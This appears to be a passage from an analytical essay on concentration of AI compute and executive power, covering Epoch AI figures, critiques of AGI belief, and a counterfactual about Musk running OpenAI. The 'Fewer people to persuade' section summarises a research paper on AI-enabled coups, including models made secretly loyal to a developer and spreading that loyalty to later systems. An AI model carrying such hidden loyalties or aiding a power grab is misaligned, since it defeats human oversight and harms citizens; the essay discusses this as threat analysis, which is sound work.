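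Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself. Google therefore depends less on Huang's Nvidia than its rivals do.

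*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, argues that the concentration was predictable. At the start of 2023, new companies seemed ready to upset the market. Two years later the main competitors were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI, and two start-ups backed by larger companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report argues that the belief in ever bigger models favors the companies that already own the most chips and data and can reach customers most easily. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take the offer as a sign that even a famous start-up needs a large company's infrastructure to reach people.

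Their June 2025 report has aged badly in one respect. It called the AI boom a bubble and said that no profitable use of AI existed or was even on the horizon. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, which doesn't prove the company was profitable but does show that customers found its products worth buying. A crash would not refute the rest of their argument, because they expect the large companies to gain from the data centres even if AI disappoints, and a crash would probably ruin start-ups that rent their chips before it ruined Google.

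A better objection is that the companies that own the most chips are mostly not the ones with the best-known models. Only Google and Meta are on both lists. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own enormous numbers of chips and rent many of them to other laboratories, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Compute is necessary, but a company with a good model and a persuasive chief executive can rent it. Hao reports that Altman sometimes phoned Nadella every day to say, "I need more." His persistence probably got OpenAI more chips, but he had to ask because OpenAI did not own them.

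The two start-ups may not stay small users for long. The five laboratories in the table together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic perhaps 15 to 20%. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration of what could follow. Suppose the two have 20% now and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then

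20% × (4/3)^t

which reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five. The growth has to slow as they run out of other people's chips to rent, so this is no forecast. It does show how quickly a modest difference in growth could leave two companies using most of the world's AI compute.

### Science fiction and faith in AGI

Lepore looks for causes in what the executives read and believe. Her Artificial State is "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations", as quoted in Szalai's *Rule by automation*. It began with sensible efforts to make government efficient, such as counting a census by machine. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview published by Hedges, she says it arose largely by accident during the 19th and 20th centuries, but that a few men who run huge companies now pursue it on purpose.

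Lepore counts among the executives' forerunners the technocracy movement of the 1930s, whose followers wanted scientists and engineers to run society without elections, banks or money. She links the movement to Silicon Valley's manifestos through Joshua Haldeman, its leader in Canada and Musk's grandfather. Haldeman died when Musk was two, so any influence must have been indirect. In Kane's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore also points to the internet libertarians of the 1990s, who declared that governments had no authority online. They wanted far less control over society than the technocrats did, but Lepore connects the two groups by arguing that a lawless internet let a few corporations grow until their leaders saw themselves as above the state. Her argument is plausible, but it attributes the leaders' power more to weak regulation than to anything they read.

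She also thinks these men misread science fiction, taking H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, which he wrote as an attack on imperialism, as a manual for conquering planets. Amodei gave his staff a history of the atomic bomb rather than science fiction, but he too took a warning as a reason to build.

Boucher and McAvan (2026) examine a similar puzzle in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos have all said they like the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist who imagined a society without money, governed mostly by benevolent machines. Millions of other people enjoyed such books and never tried to build the machines, so liking the books cannot explain much by itself.

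Szalai admires Lepore's book but doubts that better reading skills would save the billionaires or anyone else. In a Times Literary Supplement review excerpted by Book Marks, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey complains that Lepore traces the history of ideas at the expense of institutions. He likes her advice not to surrender judgement to machines but finds it of little use for reversing democratic decline. Lepore offers a partial answer in *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* (Simon, 2026), where she cites proposals such as New York's data centre moratorium, a legislative measure, as signs that citizens can still take back control.

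Belief in AGI explains more than science fiction does. The blog I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* attributes much of the motivation of staff at OpenAI and similar companies to that belief, and WKNO's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) likens the pursuit of AGI to a religion. Hao reports that Sutskever twice burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence at company retreats, which suggests that his belief was sincere and not a sales technique.

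Others suspect that the belief is mainly useful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. The founders could have believed in AGI and still wanted this definition, cynical as it looks, because a contract needs a test that accountants can apply.

Belief in AGI mattered most when there was little money to be made from AI. In 2010 an investor had to find AGI at least plausible to put $2 million into DeepMind, and in 2015 researchers turned down large salaries to join OpenAI. By 2026 AI companies' sales gave even people who doubted AGI a reason to invest. Yudkowsky believed in AGI as early as any of the executives but owns no data centres, so early belief alone was not enough to gain control of computing power.

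### Fewer people to persuade

So far even the most powerful of these executives has needed the cooperation of thousands of other people. OpenAI's staff got Altman his job back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and complaints from employees led Brockman to withdraw a $25 million political donation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. A ruler or general who seizes power has always needed soldiers to obey him and officials to keep the country running, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, he would need far fewer people to cooperate.

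"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could make a model secretly loyal to him, and that loyalty might spread into government and military systems, and even into later models that it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else. The paper recommends that companies train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

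Sutskever and Brockman made part of this argument in 2017, when they told Musk that a company close to AGI could carry on without them. The argument also affects how much personality matters, because today an executive has to act through colleagues, investors and suppliers who may object. The fewer of them he needs, the more his character matters, so Farrow and Marantz's question about Altman could become more important as AI improves.

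The danger is still some way off. People lead most AI research, even at Anthropic, and all armies still need soldiers.

Competition is another restraint. In December 2025, the laboratory with the most compute had less than three times as much as the fifth, which is far from a monopoly. Customers can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when Amodei refused its terms. But competition also prevented him from imposing limits that many people would have welcomed.

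Open-weight models also restrain the leaders, because a company cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI describes the models from China's DeepSeek as not far behind the leaders in quality. But users of open-weight models still need chips, most of which belong to the same few companies, and the developer can decide not to release the next version.

China is the largest obstacle to any American executive's control of AI worldwide. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share of AI compute at about 11% and assumes about 15% by 2031, against about 5% for Europe. That is enough to train strong models but far from enough to dominate. However, competition between the two countries does not protect the citizens of either from their own government or its favourite company, and the "AGI dictatorship" that OpenAI's founders feared could be a disaster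 even within one country.

### If Musk had won in 2017

If Sutskever and Brockman had accepted Musk's terms in September 2017 instead of sending "Honest Thoughts", Musk would have become chief executive with more than half the shares and four of the seven board seats.

Several later events would then almost certainly not have happened. Altman would not have become chief executive in 2019, so the board would not have dismissed him in 2023 and a staff revolt would not have brought him back. Musk would have had nobody to sue over the alleged theft of a charity and little reason to found xAI.

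Whether Anthropic would exist is harder to judge. Under Musk, Amodei would no longer have answered to Altman, but he would still have had to work with Brockman, and he would probably not have enjoyed working for Musk either. He might have left earlier, but raising money for his own company would have been much harder before GPT-3. He could well have gone to DeepMind, which he did consider. Without Anthropic, Altman would also have lacked his rumoured reason for rushing out ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone would still have released a similar chatbot, perhaps a year or so later, because Google researchers had published the transformer, the design the GPT models depend on, in June 2017.

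If Musk had been running OpenAI, politics would have changed more. In early 2025 he would have had an office in the White House while leading OpenAI, SpaceX and Tesla, and Altman would not have been there to announce Stargate over his objections. When Musk quarrelled with Trump that June, OpenAI's government business would have been at risk along with SpaceX's. This is the best argument that personalities matter. There might have been about the same number of leading companies, but Musk would have controlled far more of what they do.

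OpenAI would have needed enormous sums for computing power whoever led it. In 2026 alone, it plans to spend about five times Sutskever's highest estimate of what the hardware for AGI would cost. Its compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Musk knew that donations could not pay for such growth, but at the time he could not have paid for it himself either. Tesla was struggling to mass-produce its Model 3, and he later said that the company had come within about a month of bankruptcy between mid-2017 and mid-2019. Karpathy's hope that self-driving cars would soon pay for everything was also far too optimistic.

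Musk would therefore have needed a rich partner with data centres. He would have been very unlikely to go to Google, so the most likely candidates were Microsoft and Amazon, and either would have wanted something in return. With firmer control than Altman had, Musk might have got better terms, or he might have frightened the partner away.

From 2023 Musk had the AI company he had wanted in 2017, with nobody able to overrule him. It started eight years after OpenAI and without Sutskever, so its results are weak evidence of how he would have run OpenAI. Still, it also needed billions from outside investors, and at the end of 2025 it probably had the least compute of the five leading laboratories. By May 2026 Musk had agreed to rent all of its first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second to Amodei's Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.
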